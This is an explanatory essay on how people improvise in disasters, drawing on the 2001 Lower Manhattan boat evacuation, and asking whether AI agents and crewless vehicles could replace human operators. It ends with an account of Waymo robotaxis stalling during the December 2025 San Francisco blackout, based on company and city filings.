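# Human improvisation in emergencies and its replacement by AI agents

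## What disaster research says about improvisation, and the question AI agents raise

Improvisation in an emergency means acting without a ready plan, or departing from one, by using whatever people, tools and knowledge are at hand. Sociologists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly by interviewing people in towns just struck by an earthquake, flood, storm or explosion. They found that most people in disasters act sensibly, help one another and make arrangements that nobody had planned. Some of these people are operators, whose job is to run a vehicle, plant, control room or service, such as boat crews, bus drivers, dispatchers and waterworks staff. Companies and governments have begun to hand parts of these jobs to automated systems, including AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions itself, in software or through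 a machine such as a car. This raises the question of whether societies are giving up a capacity they rely on in crises, and whether AI agents can supply it instead.

### What the field studies found

*Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) dates the start of American disaster research to the late 1940s and early 1950s, when federal agencies wanted to know whether the public would panic after a nuclear attack and paid social scientists to look for clues in ordinary disasters. The researchers found that people under threat mostly coped, and by the 1960s they had enough studies to conclude that panic was not a problem in disasters, that residents carried out many of the critical tasks themselves, and that crime tended to fall.

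Much of the evidence comes from the Disaster Research Center, a group of sociologists based first at Ohio State University and later at the University of Delaware, which had done more than 535 field studies by the early 1990s. Quarantelli summed up four decades of such work in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993). He found that panic is extremely rare, and by panic he meant wild flight, aimless running about or hysterical collapse, not the fear that any sane person feels in great danger. His *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (1988) lists the conditions that panic flight seems to need: a confined space, an immediate risk to oneself, a belief that escape is still possible, and a sense of being alone. A burning theatre can meet all four, but a town after an earthquake seldom does. People who evacuate such a town mostly leave with family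 or friends, and have far fewer traffic accidents than usual. On 11 September 2001, people in and around the World Trade Center largely started and ran their own evacuation, with almost no panic, according to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council.

By Quarantelli's account, survivors typically carry out more than 90 percent of the rescues in a disaster, and often begin before the danger has fully passed. The best counts come from earthquakes. *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response* (Twigg and Mosel, 2017), a review of 120 documents from around the world, cites a study of seven settlements in southern Italy after the 1980 earthquake. Untrained survivors from the same village had saved 90 percent of the people rescued from collapsed buildings. For the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, estimates of the share freed by local people before the emergency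 services arrived range from 60 to 90 percent. Timing explains much of this, because the chance of surviving under rubble drops steeply within a day, and a professional team may still be on the road. Neighbours also know the layout of the street and the building, and who was probably at home.

These figures deserve some caution because the Kobe estimates span thirty percentage points and the research leans heavily towards a few richer countries. The shares from Kobe and Italy also may not hold for a flood that comes with two days' warning, since a sudden earthquake leaves more of the rescue to whoever is nearest. Still, studies of quite different events had similar results. After the 1999 Marmara earthquake in Turkey, 34 percent of the victims in one survey said that the most help at first had come from family, neighbours and their own efforts, while 10.3 percent mentioned the state. In a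 flood in Denver, 42 percent of the families who evacuated went to relatives and 3.5 percent to official shelters.

### Who responds

The Denver figures come from *A Perspective on Disaster Planning* (Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps, 1972), which draws on more than 100 community disasters to describe the full range of groups that respond, from fire brigades to strangers with shovels. It sorts the groups by whether they do their regular tasks or new ones, and by whether their members work within their old structure of relationships or a new one.

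| | Regular tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Old structure** | *Established*: a city fire department fights fires after an earthquake | *Extending*: a construction company digs through debris with its own crews and machines after a tornado |
| **New structure** | *Expanding*: Red Cross volunteers run a shelter after a hurricane, under the local chapter's permanent staff | *Emergent*: a city manager, a county civil defence director, a highway patrol officer and an army engineer jointly coordinate the response to a flood |

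An emergent group did not exist before the disaster and forms to meet a need that the disaster created. It may consist of neighbours digging with their hands, but the example in the table is a group of on-duty officials. Dynes and colleagues thought extending organisations were probably the most numerous of the four types in a major disaster. They join in because they care about the community or because they own something that has suddenly become useful. For example, a construction firm has diggers and a radio club has radio sets, and both have people who can operate the equipment.

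The four types also tend to arrive in a rough order, with established organisations first and the more important emergent groups last, because many emergent groups form to coordinate everyone else. Rescue parties like those in the Italian villages are an exception, since survivors near a collapsed building start digging within minutes.

### Improvisation and planning

Tricia Wachtendorf, a sociologist at the Disaster Research Center, distinguishes three kinds of improvisation. In reproductive improvisation, people recreate a capacity they have lost. In adaptive improvisation, they alter an existing capacity to meet a changed demand. In creative improvisation, they produce a capacity for which they had no model.

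Some examples come from New York in September 2001, and Wachtendorf and her colleague James Kendra describe several of them in an essay for the SSRC. The attacks destroyed the city's emergency operations centre, from which its agencies were supposed to direct the response, and there was no back-up. Staff set up a substitute in the Police Academy library and later on a pier in the Hudson, which is a clear case of reproductive improvisation. The city also had no plan for clearing the ruins and recovering the remains of the dead. The organisations that took on the job built a very large operation out of contractors they knew from routine work, which looks more like adaptation. Boats evacuated people from Lower Manhattan on the day of the attacks without any plan for a mass evacuation, which fits the creative kind.

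In *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management*, Kendra and Wachtendorf treat improvisation as a capacity distinct from planning. They reject the view, often held by emergency managers, that improvisation is a sign somebody failed to plan. A plan sets out what people ought to do, and they improvise to meet the needs that actually arise. Kendra and Wachtendorf also cite the sociologist Kathleen Tierney's remark that an event that requires no improvisation is probably not a disaster. This is nearly true by definition, since researchers commonly define a disaster as an event that exceeds a community's ability to cope.

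Improvisation is distinct from planning but can still depend on it. New York's substitute operations centre came together quickly in part because the agencies had held frequent exercises and had prepared together for the feared Y2K computer problems, so people already knew what such a centre was for and who had which resources. Wachtendorf and Kendra compare the improviser to a jazz musician, who draws on training, experience and an understanding with the other players. They also list what organisations need for their people to improvise well, including authority to make decisions close to the action, an ability to drop habits that have suddenly become obsolete, and rewards that tolerate honest error. Many organisations lack these. According to *Planning to improvise*, a paper on crisis response, planners still favour centralised command and control, although decades of research have documented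 how much an effective response depends on individuals who improvise within their roles.

### Hurricane Katrina and the limits of improvisation

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and the levees of New Orleans broke. The rescue by boat and helicopter went well. The storm wrecked the Coast Guard's station at Gulfport, Mississippi, but the Coast Guard worked outside its normal scope and rescued an estimated 22,000 people or more. Civilians joined in a flotilla of boats, some in response to appeals and others unasked. Wachtendorf and Kendra attribute the success to commanders who could act fairly independently in the field, experienced crews, versatile training, and a vision of the task shared by the Coast Guard and the civilians.

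*Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe* (Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli, 2006) is a more systematic study of the first three weeks in Louisiana, covering hotels, hospitals, neighbourhood groups, rescue teams and the government's Joint Field Office. Most of the improvisations it found had helped, and some broke the law. In *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (Barsky, Trainor and Torres, 2006), a New Orleans law enforcement official describes residents without clean drinking water who took trucks from the local water plant and drove them around to hand out water.

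Elsewhere people had the right equipment and did not improvise. Trucks of ice requisitioned by the Federal Emergency Management Agency reached their destinations, but the crews reportedly called the head office for advice instead of unloading. Officials said they had buses but no drivers. Amtrak, the passenger railway, said its offer of a train had been refused, while the mayor said he had never heard of the offer. Wachtendorf and Kendra took these stories from early news reports and warned that they might not all prove accurate. They concluded that the levels of government never formed a shared understanding of what was happening or what each of them should do.

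Improvisation can also do harm, especially when it rests on false information. Louisiana's governor at first put search and rescue ahead of every other task. Tierney and colleagues recount that within three days she and the mayor had ordered officers to pursue lawbreakers instead, while people were still stranded in the flood. Press stories about armed gangs and about murders in the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had taken shelter, influenced such decisions. The murder stories later proved groundless. Dynes and colleagues had warned in 1972 that finding out what was going on was far more important than acting at once.

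The amount of crime after Katrina is still disputed. In 64 interviews, Barsky and colleagues found no agreed line between looting and taking things needed to survive. One police officer thought that 75 percent of cases involved necessities, while an evacuee thought that 80 percent involved luxuries. The researchers compared the 237 arrests at a makeshift jail by 28 September with an average of 48.7 thefts and burglaries a day in 2004, and suggested that crime had fallen. The comparison is weak because it sets arrests against offences and because the storm had disrupted policing and record-keeping.

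Frailing and Harper (2010), in *School Kids and Oil Rigs*, used burglary as a stand-in for looting and found significantly higher rates in New Orleans around Katrina than around the hurricanes of 1947 and 1965. The rates were already higher in the month before Katrina, which suggests that the state of the city mattered as much as the disaster. Van Brown (2026), in *Forecasting Crime During Disaster*, compares New Orleans in 2005 with New York during the 1977 blackout and argues that unemployment, existing crime and the stability of law enforcement help predict whether crime breaks out. Some offences also happen out of sight, and Van Brown notes that requests for restraining orders rose by half in Santa Cruz after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. The older researchers accepted that widespread looting occurred that same year on the Caribbean island of St Croix, after a hurricane flattened most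 of the buildings and left the government powerless. Their finding holds best for typical disasters in places that were not under severe strain beforehand.

Help does not reach everyone equally. Anderson (2008) notes in *Mobilization of the Black Community Following Hurricane Katrina* that the storm hit Black residents particularly hard because they were already more vulnerable. Informal aid can widen such gaps because it goes through people's existing social ties. Twigg and Mosel report that after the 2010 earthquake in Port-au-Prince, Haiti, groups with strong social networks reached the aid agencies and obtained shelter, while poorer people with fewer connections went without.

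There can also be too much help. Researchers call the rush of people and goods towards a disaster "convergence". *A Need to Help*, a study of volunteers after the attacks of 11 September, describes service organisations that could not handle the number of people who offered to help. Some 30,000 to 40,000 unaffiliated volunteers came to the ruins of the World Trade Center. Such crowds block roads and use up food and shelter, and Quarantelli found that without very good planning they often hinder the organisations they came to help. Untrained rescuers can also make it harder to get victims out of the rubble, as volunteers without equipment or technical understanding did after the 1995 earthquake on Sakhalin, in the Russian Far East. Miners and workers from oil and gas plants also came, bringing equipment, and helped to free people from the buildings.

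### The argument about AI agents

Those miners are the kind of people with whom the argument about automation is concerned. It has four steps.

1. People improvise in crises, and much of what they improvise helps.
2. Part of this improvisation depends on operators who are present with equipment, access, discretion and practice.
3. Replacement by automated systems removes the operators, or leaves them in place and removes their practice.
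4. AI agents do not supply an equivalent.

If all four hold, a society that automates these jobs loses something it will need in the next disaster, even if the systems do the everyday work better.

The third step covers two different losses. Loss by absence occurs when the person who would have improvised is no longer on the job. A ferry captain whose post has gone, for example, still lives in the city and knows the harbour but has no ferry. Loss by disuse occurs when people still on the job try to improvise and fail because they have lost skills or knowledge they no longer practise, as might happen to waterworks staff who have not opened a valve by hand for ten years. Regular drills might cure loss by disuse but not loss by absence, because there is nobody on the bridge or in the driver's seat to improvise.

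Field studies support the first step well, within the limits that Katrina and Sakhalin show. The most famous of them do not settle the second step, though they are often quoted as if they did. The villagers who made 90 percent of the rescues in southern Italy had no training and were acting as neighbours. They were bystanders, members of the public who happen to be present in an emergency and may help, and they would have been there even if the local buses had been driverless. If bystanders did all the improvising in disasters, a country could automate every job without losing any of that improvisation. High counts of rescues by neighbours therefore do not support the second step, and they count somewhat against it, because they leave fewer rescues that operators could have made.

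The evidence has to come from tasks that bystanders cannot do. Quarantelli notes that neighbours can find a victim but cannot operate on one or give a transfusion, and that private citizens are not much good at clearing heavy debris, restoring electric power or testing water for pollution. Dynes and colleagues add working with most radio equipment and removing dangerous power lines. They point out that nobody can train people for such work once the emergency has begun, so organisations have to make do with the skills already at hand. They also observe that generators and bulldozers are easy to borrow from the next town, but that planners occasionally forget that some of this equipment needs a skilled person to run it.

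There is some support of this sort for each of the four things that operators are supposed to bring: equipment, access, discretion and practice. The miners on Sakhalin brought equipment, as do the construction companies that clear streets after a tornado. People often have access through their jobs, as a plant's own staff do and as the contractors whom New York's agencies already knew did. Quarantelli found that staff at middle and lower levels often use discretion when senior people are out of reach, making decisions that they would not normally make. He adds in his 1988 paper that rescuers break into locked buildings and ignore traffic rules without anyone treating these as offences. Practice is the hardest to observe, though Kendra saw its effects among the mariners of the 2001 boat evacuation. In *Are we prepared for another 9-11?* (2011), he attributes their part in it to ordinary seafaring,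 which requires people to stay alert for surprises and be ready for anything.

Operators also tend to stay at their posts. Planners used to fear that they would go home to their families, but Quarantelli's review found that this is not a major problem, especially among people whose work is needed in the crisis.

These examples show that operators matter for some tasks, but not how large their part is, because there is no figure for operators comparable to the one for Italian villagers. Automation may also reduce what bystanders can do. The people who drove the water trucks in New Orleans were bystanders, and they could not have used trucks that had no controls for a driver.

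### The opposing case

Someone who thinks this worry is misplaced can find good support in the same literature. People who no longer drive or steer for a living will still be neighbours and bystanders who can help. Kendra and Wachtendorf told Delaware Public Media (2016) that much of what a disaster involves is smaller activities "that anybody can do". Dynes and colleagues also found that a stricken community's usual problem is too many people wanting to help.

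Automation also prevents emergencies every day. Dynes and colleagues estimated that major American disasters killed an average of around 200 people a year in the period before 1972. Road crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. If driverless cars prevented even 1% of those deaths, they would save at least as many people as those disasters killed, and the country could still be safer after a considerable loss of improvisation in disasters. Such an average does hide rare catastrophes like Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than a thousand people. But a defender of automation can reply that nobody would keep a dangerous technology in daily use because its operators might help in a disaster once in a generation.

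People under stress make mistakes. They usually respond to a warning with disbelief at first, and explain away the early signs of danger as a truck backfiring or a gust of wind, which Quarantelli calls the normalcy bias. Key officials work around the clock until their judgement fails, and their replacements often lack vital information because nobody wrote it down. In New Orleans, the crews of the ice trucks were there with their equipment but waited for orders. The buses without drivers are an even bigger problem for the four-step argument, because only the operators were missing, and a bus that needed no driver could have set off if it could find its way through a flooded city.

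Finally, AI agents may improvise well. *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management* (2007) develops a theory of improvisation from research on jazz, implements it in computer code and illustrates how the program improvises in an emergency. One illustration is weak evidence about real disasters, but the agents of 2026 are far more general than that program. Nothing in the sociologists' account restricts improvisation to humans. Improvisation requires a large repertoire, a good reading of the situation and an understanding with others. An agent could draw its repertoire from the records of every well-documented disaster, and it does not get tired or frightened.

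Two of the conditions on Wachtendorf and Kendra's list look harder for an AI agent to meet. The first is authority to decide close to the action, which depends on what a company or a law lets the agent do, however able it is. The second is dropping a habit that has suddenly become obsolete, an ability that experiments can measure. So the dispute depends mainly on two questions that the classic field studies leave open: how much of the improvisation in a crisis comes from operators, and how AI agents behave when the world no longer matches what they have learned to expect.

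### Where the evidence can come from

The boat evacuation of 2001 is the most promising case for the dependence on operators (step two), because many of those who took part were at work on their own vessels when it began. The robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan are relevant to loss by absence (step three), since there was no driver in the car to move it, and to whether an automated system can take the driver's place (step four). They also raise the danger of common-mode failure, in which one fault or shared reaction makes many units fail in the same way at once, a danger that separate human drivers rarely pose. Tests of language-model agents in changed surroundings examine the fourth step apart from the mechanics of any vehicle. AI systems in emergency operations and call centres offer a more hopeful case for the same step, because an agent there may help a dispatcher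 improvise without replacing the dispatcher.

Loss by disuse needs different evidence. Experiments with pilots and doctors can show whether skill fades when automation does the work. Cyberattacks on infrastructure show whether staff still have a manual fallback, the ability to run a system by hand when its automation is unavailable. Rules for driverless cars in emergencies relate to the fourth step, because the issue is whether law and design can restore some of the access and discretion lost with the driver, for instance by giving firefighters a way to move an empty car. Crewless ships raise a legal problem that involves both absence and replacement. The duty to rescue people at sea has traditionally fallen on a ship's master, and a crewless ship has nobody on board to pull a swimmer out of the water.

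## The evacuation of Lower Manhattan by boat in September 2001

On 11 September 2001, ferries, tugs, tour boats and private craft carried several hundred thousand people away from the southern end of Manhattan in about ten hours. By most accounts it was the largest evacuation by water in history, and it followed no plan. For their book *American Dunkirk*, Kendra and Wachtendorf interviewed 100 participants, including captains, waterfront workers, harbour pilots and Coast Guard officials. The interviews show in more detail how much the response depended on boat operators.

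### From the first plane to the last boat

Patrick Harris was aboard his sailboat, the *Ventura*, in North Cove, a small marina beside the World Trade Center, when the first plane struck at 8:46 a.m. He radioed the Coast Guard on the emergency channel, and was very likely the first mariner to do so, according to Power & Motoryacht's *Excerpt from American Dunkirk* (2021). After the second plane struck at 9:03, the authorities shut the bridges and tunnels and the Coast Guard closed the harbour. The South Tower fell at 9:59 and the North Tower at 10:28. The burning site blocked the way north from the tip of the island, so many people fleeing the dust ended up at the water's edge.

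Lieutenant Michael Day, who headed the Coast Guard's waterways branch in New York, described the service's part in the evacuation in *Attack on America*, a U.S. Coast Guard interview from April 2002. He and his colleagues did not at first think the crash was a Coast Guard matter, and they sent a 41-foot boat more or less as a courtesy. When the South Tower fell, the harbour's vessel traffic service lost its radar picture and called for any available vessel to assist. Day then crossed to Manhattan on the *New York*, a 200-foot boat belonging to the Sandy Hook pilots, who guide ships through the harbour. He arrived at about 11 or 11:30, by his estimate, and broadcast an appeal from the boat for volunteers to report to Governors Island. The Coast Guard Foundation quotes him as saying that the idea came from seeing a small boat at the tip of Manhattan, which he thought would flip over because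 so many people were trying to board it.

Many crews set out without waiting for a call. Some were already under way when it came, and others heard about it only much later. Circle Line, a sightseeing company, moved about 30,000 people on six boats, and one of its executives said "we just started doing it". When Day arrived, a great many boats were converging on Lower Manhattan, so he mainly used his broadcasts to organise a fleet that was already forming.

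Nobody knows how many people the boats carried. The South Street Seaport Museum estimates 300,000 and the Coast Guard estimates 500,000, while some counts are closer to 270,000. Day thought he had 100 to 120 vessels. The Old Salt Blog's *All Available Boats* gives a total of more than 100 from over 60 companies, and other counts reach 150. The vessels ranged from Staten Island ferries that could carry about 6,000 people to rubber dinghies that could carry two or three.

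The argument about operators depends more on how many people each company moved. NY Waterway, a commuter ferry company, moved nearly 150,000 people with 24 boats. Adding Circle Line's 30,000 gives 36 percent of the highest estimate of the total and 60 percent of the museum's. These figures are rough, but they leave little doubt that professional crews on passenger vessels did a large part of the work, which bystanders with their own boats could not have done in their place.

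### What the crews improvised

Almost everything the crews improvised depended on at least one of four things: a vessel already in the harbour, local knowledge, prior acquaintance among the people involved, and authority to depart from rules. Operators bring equipment, access, discretion and practice to other disasters. Acquaintance was an additional factor here, and Day thought it mattered a great deal.

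**Landing places.** People boarded at the Battery, at Pier 11 on the East River, at the Staten Island Ferry terminal and along the Hudson. Day had brought the guidebook for OpSail 2000, a gathering of sailing ships the year before, because it listed evacuation points, helicopter pads and places for ambulances to wait. Most boat operators had never heard of the OpSail plan and relied on their own knowledge of the harbour. The pilots, who serve a 14-year apprenticeship, knew it best. When relief supplies began to overrun North Cove, they and the tug captains helped to pick more landing places at the Battery and Chelsea Piers. They also suggested making room in North Cove by towing out the private yachts, which were worth millions of dollars each. Day agreed without knowing what permission this would normally require, and tugs towed a string of the yachts up the Hudson.

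The crowds on the piers were dense, and some boats were badly overloaded. Ken Concepcion, a civilian marine inspector, offered to go ashore because he knew how many people each kind of boat could take. He put on coveralls and a cap marked with the Coast Guard's name and took a handheld radio. Day dropped off petty officers at other piers to work with the police. Managing the boarding depended on expert knowledge of the vessels. It also depended on looking official, which is why Day had asked a colleague to fetch a Coast Guard flag for the pilot boat.

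**Traffic and destinations.** Day had the tugs wait off Governors Island and called them in one or two at a time. The radio channels were so crowded that his crew later directed boats into North Cove with hand signals from the bow. The Coast Guard told the crews of VIP Cruises, a dinner-boat company, where to take their first load of passengers. After that the crews chose for themselves, sometimes going to Liberty Landing in New Jersey and sometimes to a marina farther north. Day's group noticed that people could walk across the Brooklyn Bridge and told the police, who opened it to pedestrians, which Day said "helped quite a bit".

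A vessel's Certificate of Inspection limits how many passengers and crew it may carry. According to Kendra and Wachtendorf's *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, the Coast Guard let its inspectors on the piers exceed the passenger limits at their discretion. An inspector could err by overloading a boat or by leaving behind people it could have carried, and the change gave the decision to experienced people who could see both the boat and the crowd. Day also let a captain run a ferry with 350 people without the required crew, after finding some New Jersey state troopers to handle the lines and keep a lookout. He allowed boats to refuel one another on the water, which the regulations forbade. When a man objected that refuelling at the site needed a permit, Day cited a "hierarchy of laws" doctrine that he had made up on the spot. He could do this because he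 was a Coast Guard officer and because he trusted his commander, Rear Admiral Richard Bennis, to back anyone who did the right thing and could explain why.

Mark Phillips, who ran VIP Cruises, was in Brooklyn when the attacks began. He and several captains reached North Cove and found their boats under drifts of dust. The *Royal Princess* needed more crew than they had, so Harris of the *Ventura* joined, along with two foreign tourists with no boating experience. Later the company's boats carried body bags and medical teams, served as dining rooms for firefighters, and took on gurneys for a treatment area. Ken Peterson, a port captain at the tugboat company Reinauer, took over much of the tug coordination. When a coupling began to fail on a fireboat that was pumping water to the ruins, he broadcast a request for fittings and a welder, and the crews repaired the coupling.

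Crews could divide the work quickly, partly because they already knew one another. Tugs assist almost every ship that a pilot brings in, so pilots and tug captains dealt with each other daily. Day had worked at the Port Authority for eight months and had visited many of the harbour's companies. He had planned to share a car into Manhattan that morning with Andrew McGovern, the Sandy Hook pilot who offered the pilot boat. Day thought there was only one degree of separation among the responders.

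### Rebuilding the emergency operations centre

While the boats were running, the city's Office of Emergency Management had nowhere to work. Its operations centre at 7 World Trade Center could hold representatives of 70 to 75 agencies. Richard Rotanz, the deputy director for planning, went back there after the second plane struck and learned from federal agents that other planes were unaccounted for. He and his colleagues evacuated the building, which collapsed that afternoon. Rotanz (2002) recounts in *New York City Office of Emergency Management Response to 911* that both towers came down around him as he moved about the site, and that he escaped with a concussion. The office lost its equipment, but all its staff survived.

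They started with a mobile command bus on West Street and a roll call by phone, pager and radio. They stayed at the Police Academy for two or three days before moving to Pier 92, a cruise ship pier. By 20 September the centre had 140 agencies, about twice the usual number for a full activation, and at times more than 1,000 people were on the pier. Rotanz had about a dozen planning staff to run the centre. A colleague gave him a clicker to count the questions people asked him in a day, and he threw it away when the count passed 1,700 at two in the afternoon.

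Pier 92 was available partly by luck, because the office had arranged to use it on 12 September for a drill on distributing medicine after a biological attack. Staff kept their working relationships from earlier exercises and the old centre's layout, which grouped agencies by function around a central podium. They also introduced E-Team, a web-based program for tracking supply requests that they had chosen before the attacks. Few of the people at the pier had used it, and one logistics officer complained that the middle of an emergency was a bad time for new software. The program proved useful in November, when an airliner crashed in Queens and staff used it to manage the response.

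Other parts of the centre were new. Specialists from the city, universities and a software company built a mapping unit that grew until it had its own customer service desk. Some of its staff were Hunter College students who came through a professor's contacts (Wachtendorf and Kendra, 2004, *Considering Convergence, Coordination, and Social Capital in Disasters*). The office's visitor badges had been lost with the building, so staff printed paper ones and replaced them over several weeks with plastic photo badges. Contractors found a way around the new system. A supervisor with 20 temporary badges would send 20 workers into a building, have one of them bring all the badges out, and then use them to take in 19 more. This got buildings repaired, but it also defeated a control meant to keep people out of a dangerous site.

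According to the SSRC's *Strength of a City*, management of the response continued without interruption after the centre was lost. On the waterfront, the boat crews and the Coast Guard largely managed on their own. Day walked into the ruins that night to try to contact the Office of Emergency Management, several hours after the last large crowds had left by boat. The city therefore carried out its biggest evacuation with very little direction from the office that would normally have coordinated it.

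The rebuilt centre gives some support to the view that people matter more than equipment. The office lost a costly facility but kept its staff, and it was working again within days. A city with crewless ferries would be in roughly the opposite position, with all its equipment and few people who knew how to use it in unfamiliar ways. However, much of the skill at Pier 92 came from outsiders. Rotanz recalled that emergency managers sent by the state and federal governments sat down as if they had worked there for years. Evidently, people with experience from elsewhere could stand in well for those who normally did the job.

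### What a crewless fleet could have done

Suppose the large ferries had no crew and a few controllers directed them from a room on shore, using cameras and radio links. No such fleet existed in New York in 2001, so the comparison that follows is reasoning from the accounts of that day, not evidence.

Those ferries could probably have carried a large share of the evacuees. NY Waterway and Circle Line moved so many people because they had large boats and ran them back and forth, and a trip from a Manhattan pier to a New Jersey terminal is close to a commuter ferry's daily work. People had to improvise to start these trips and keep them going in a closed harbour, but most passengers may have had a fairly ordinary crossing. Controllers with permission to act could have sent the ferries out as early as the human crews left.

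AI agents might have done some things better. Sensors could have measured how low each hull sat in the water, which worried Day, who had to judge it by eye. Controllers who could see the whole harbour might have sent injured people straight to waiting ambulances, whereas Day heard rival offers from Ellis Island and Brooklyn over a crowded radio. Coast Guard and police vessels delayed Phillips and his captains on the way to their boats by repeatedly stopping and questioning them. A crewless boat at the pier would not have had to wait for a crew or expose one to the dust.

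Much of the other work needed people on board. Controllers running crewless boats from shore could not have helped an injured person across a gap, set up a treatment area among the dinner tables or repaired a coupling. They would also have found it hard to make use of bystanders such as the two tourists on the *Royal Princess*, who were able to help because a captain was there to show them what to do.

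Communications would have been a serious weakness. The traffic service lost its radar picture, mobile phones stopped working, and Day soon lost contact with his base. A captain can carry on by sight, but a ferry that needs a link to the shore might have stopped, and if every ferry used the same link, they might all have stopped together. The control room could also have been in the part of the city that people were fleeing, as the emergency operations centre was. An AI agent on board would depend less on the link, since it could steer by its own sensors and talk to passengers. It would still need some way to handle a rope, and permission to leave a closed harbour or exceed a passenger limit.

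One safeguard would be to keep a wheelhouse with manual controls on each ferry so that mariners from elsewhere could take over. Phillips's captains came from Brooklyn and got a large boat moving with a makeshift crew. This would prevent some of the loss caused by the absence of crews, but only while the city had enough professional mariners who were in practice.

### How much weight the case can bear

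The evacuation is famous because it went well, and its success may make the decisions behind it look better than they were. Day let a ferry with 350 people run without its proper crew and remembers hoping that nothing would happen to it. If it had capsized, people would probably cite the same decision as an example of recklessness. He recalled three deaths in the operation, including a tug captain's, all from heart attacks. Some of the success was luck, given how many boats were low in the water and how many near misses there were in North Cove.

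The conditions also made the evacuation easier. The sky was clear, the crossings were short, and one of the busiest harbours in the country was full of boats on a working morning. No further attack came, although everyone assumed that another was imminent, as The Diplomat's *How the Coast Guard Evacuated Southern Manhattan on 9/11* (2014) recalls. The same crews might have evacuated far fewer people in a storm, at night or under fire. Good weather would also have helped a crewless fleet, so the conditions do not clearly favour either human crews or AI agents.

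It is also unclear how many lives the boats saved. Day expected many badly injured people, but they never came, and the injuries he heard about were mostly sprains and broken bones from running. Many people walked north or over the Brooklyn Bridge. The boats spared many others hours in smoke and dust, and would have mattered much more if there had been another attack or a large fire at the tip of the island. But not everyone they carried would otherwise have died, so the number of passengers should not be compared with the share of earthquake victims whom neighbours dug out of the rubble.

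The testimony is better than for most disasters. Researchers from the Disaster Research Center began fieldwork within two days, and the Coast Guard recorded Day's account within seven months. But interviews with people who took part contain little about captains who stayed away or ideas that failed, and there was no similar city with plenty of boats but few crews to compare with New York. The evacuation therefore supports the claim that operators can be indispensable when a task needs vessels and people who can handle them. We cannot infer from it how often disasters require both, or how many passengers would have been left on the piers if the ferries had been autonomous.

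## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

Nobody has tried to evacuate a city with crewless ferries, but driverless taxis have been through emergencies on land. In December 2025, robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at dark traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco. In March 2026, more than a hundred cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads in Wuhan. None of the cars had a driver who could pull over. The causes differed, and extra staff would have helped in San Francisco but probably not in Wuhan.

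### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, the streets jammed, and the city's emergency management department advised residents to stay at home. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and that rail services also had to cut back.

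In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that its cars recognise a dead traffic signal and treat the junction as a four-way stop, where they stop and wait their turn. Sometimes the software cannot determine whether it is safe to go, and the car requests remote assistance, which is advice or permission from a person elsewhere. The car stays where it is until someone answers, usually quickly.

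According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the helpers answer questions from the cars, and the software can use or reject the answers. The helpers do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Signals typically take a quarter of a second or less each way, even to helpers abroad, so a long wait usually means that no helper is free.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the blackout, explained that the company had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time hundreds of cars met one dark junction after another. The first signals failed at about noon, and by Waymo's account its cars coped for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 p.m. the cars sent far more requests than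 usual, and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the jams. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

Waymo says the cars could reach the helpers but sent them too many requests. Outside experts had first suspected that the cars lost their mobile connection. If Waymo is right, the cars lacked the authority to decide on the spot and the ability to drop an outdated habit, two of Wachtendorf and Kendra's conditions for good improvisation. They could cross most dark junctions unaided, but in doubtful cases they had to ask, and they kept asking even when the answers came so slowly that waiting for them was a hazard.

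### What the company and the city counted

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases, though some of those cars were already parked out of the way. Waymo also said that some of the stops were unrelated to traffic lights, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

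Some reports mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the local public broadcaster's story on a March hearing, mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote in its summary of the same hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Only 829 were in the area. They stopped an average of 1.9 times each, though some may not have stopped at all and others may have stopped many times.

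The city's figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed together with the police, fire and emergency departments. They show 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the telephone line that Waymo keeps for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in all, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers also had about 40% more emergency calls than usual to answer that day.

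Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department in three cases. Firefighters had to move one car at the burning substation so that more units could get in. Another blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher who had called for the car's removal was still on hold ten minutes later. Stalled cars also held up public transport vehicles in seven incidents, in one case for 41 minutes.

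Waymo and SFMTA disagree about how many cars first responders had to move themselves. Waymo knew of two, while SFMTA found at least four incidents in which responders had recorded doing so. SFMTA thought the true number was probably higher because responders had more urgent work than keeping records. The counts of all manual retrievals are closer. A Waymo spokesman gave 62, SFCTA gave at least 63, and SFMTA inferred up to 64 from the 96% figure.

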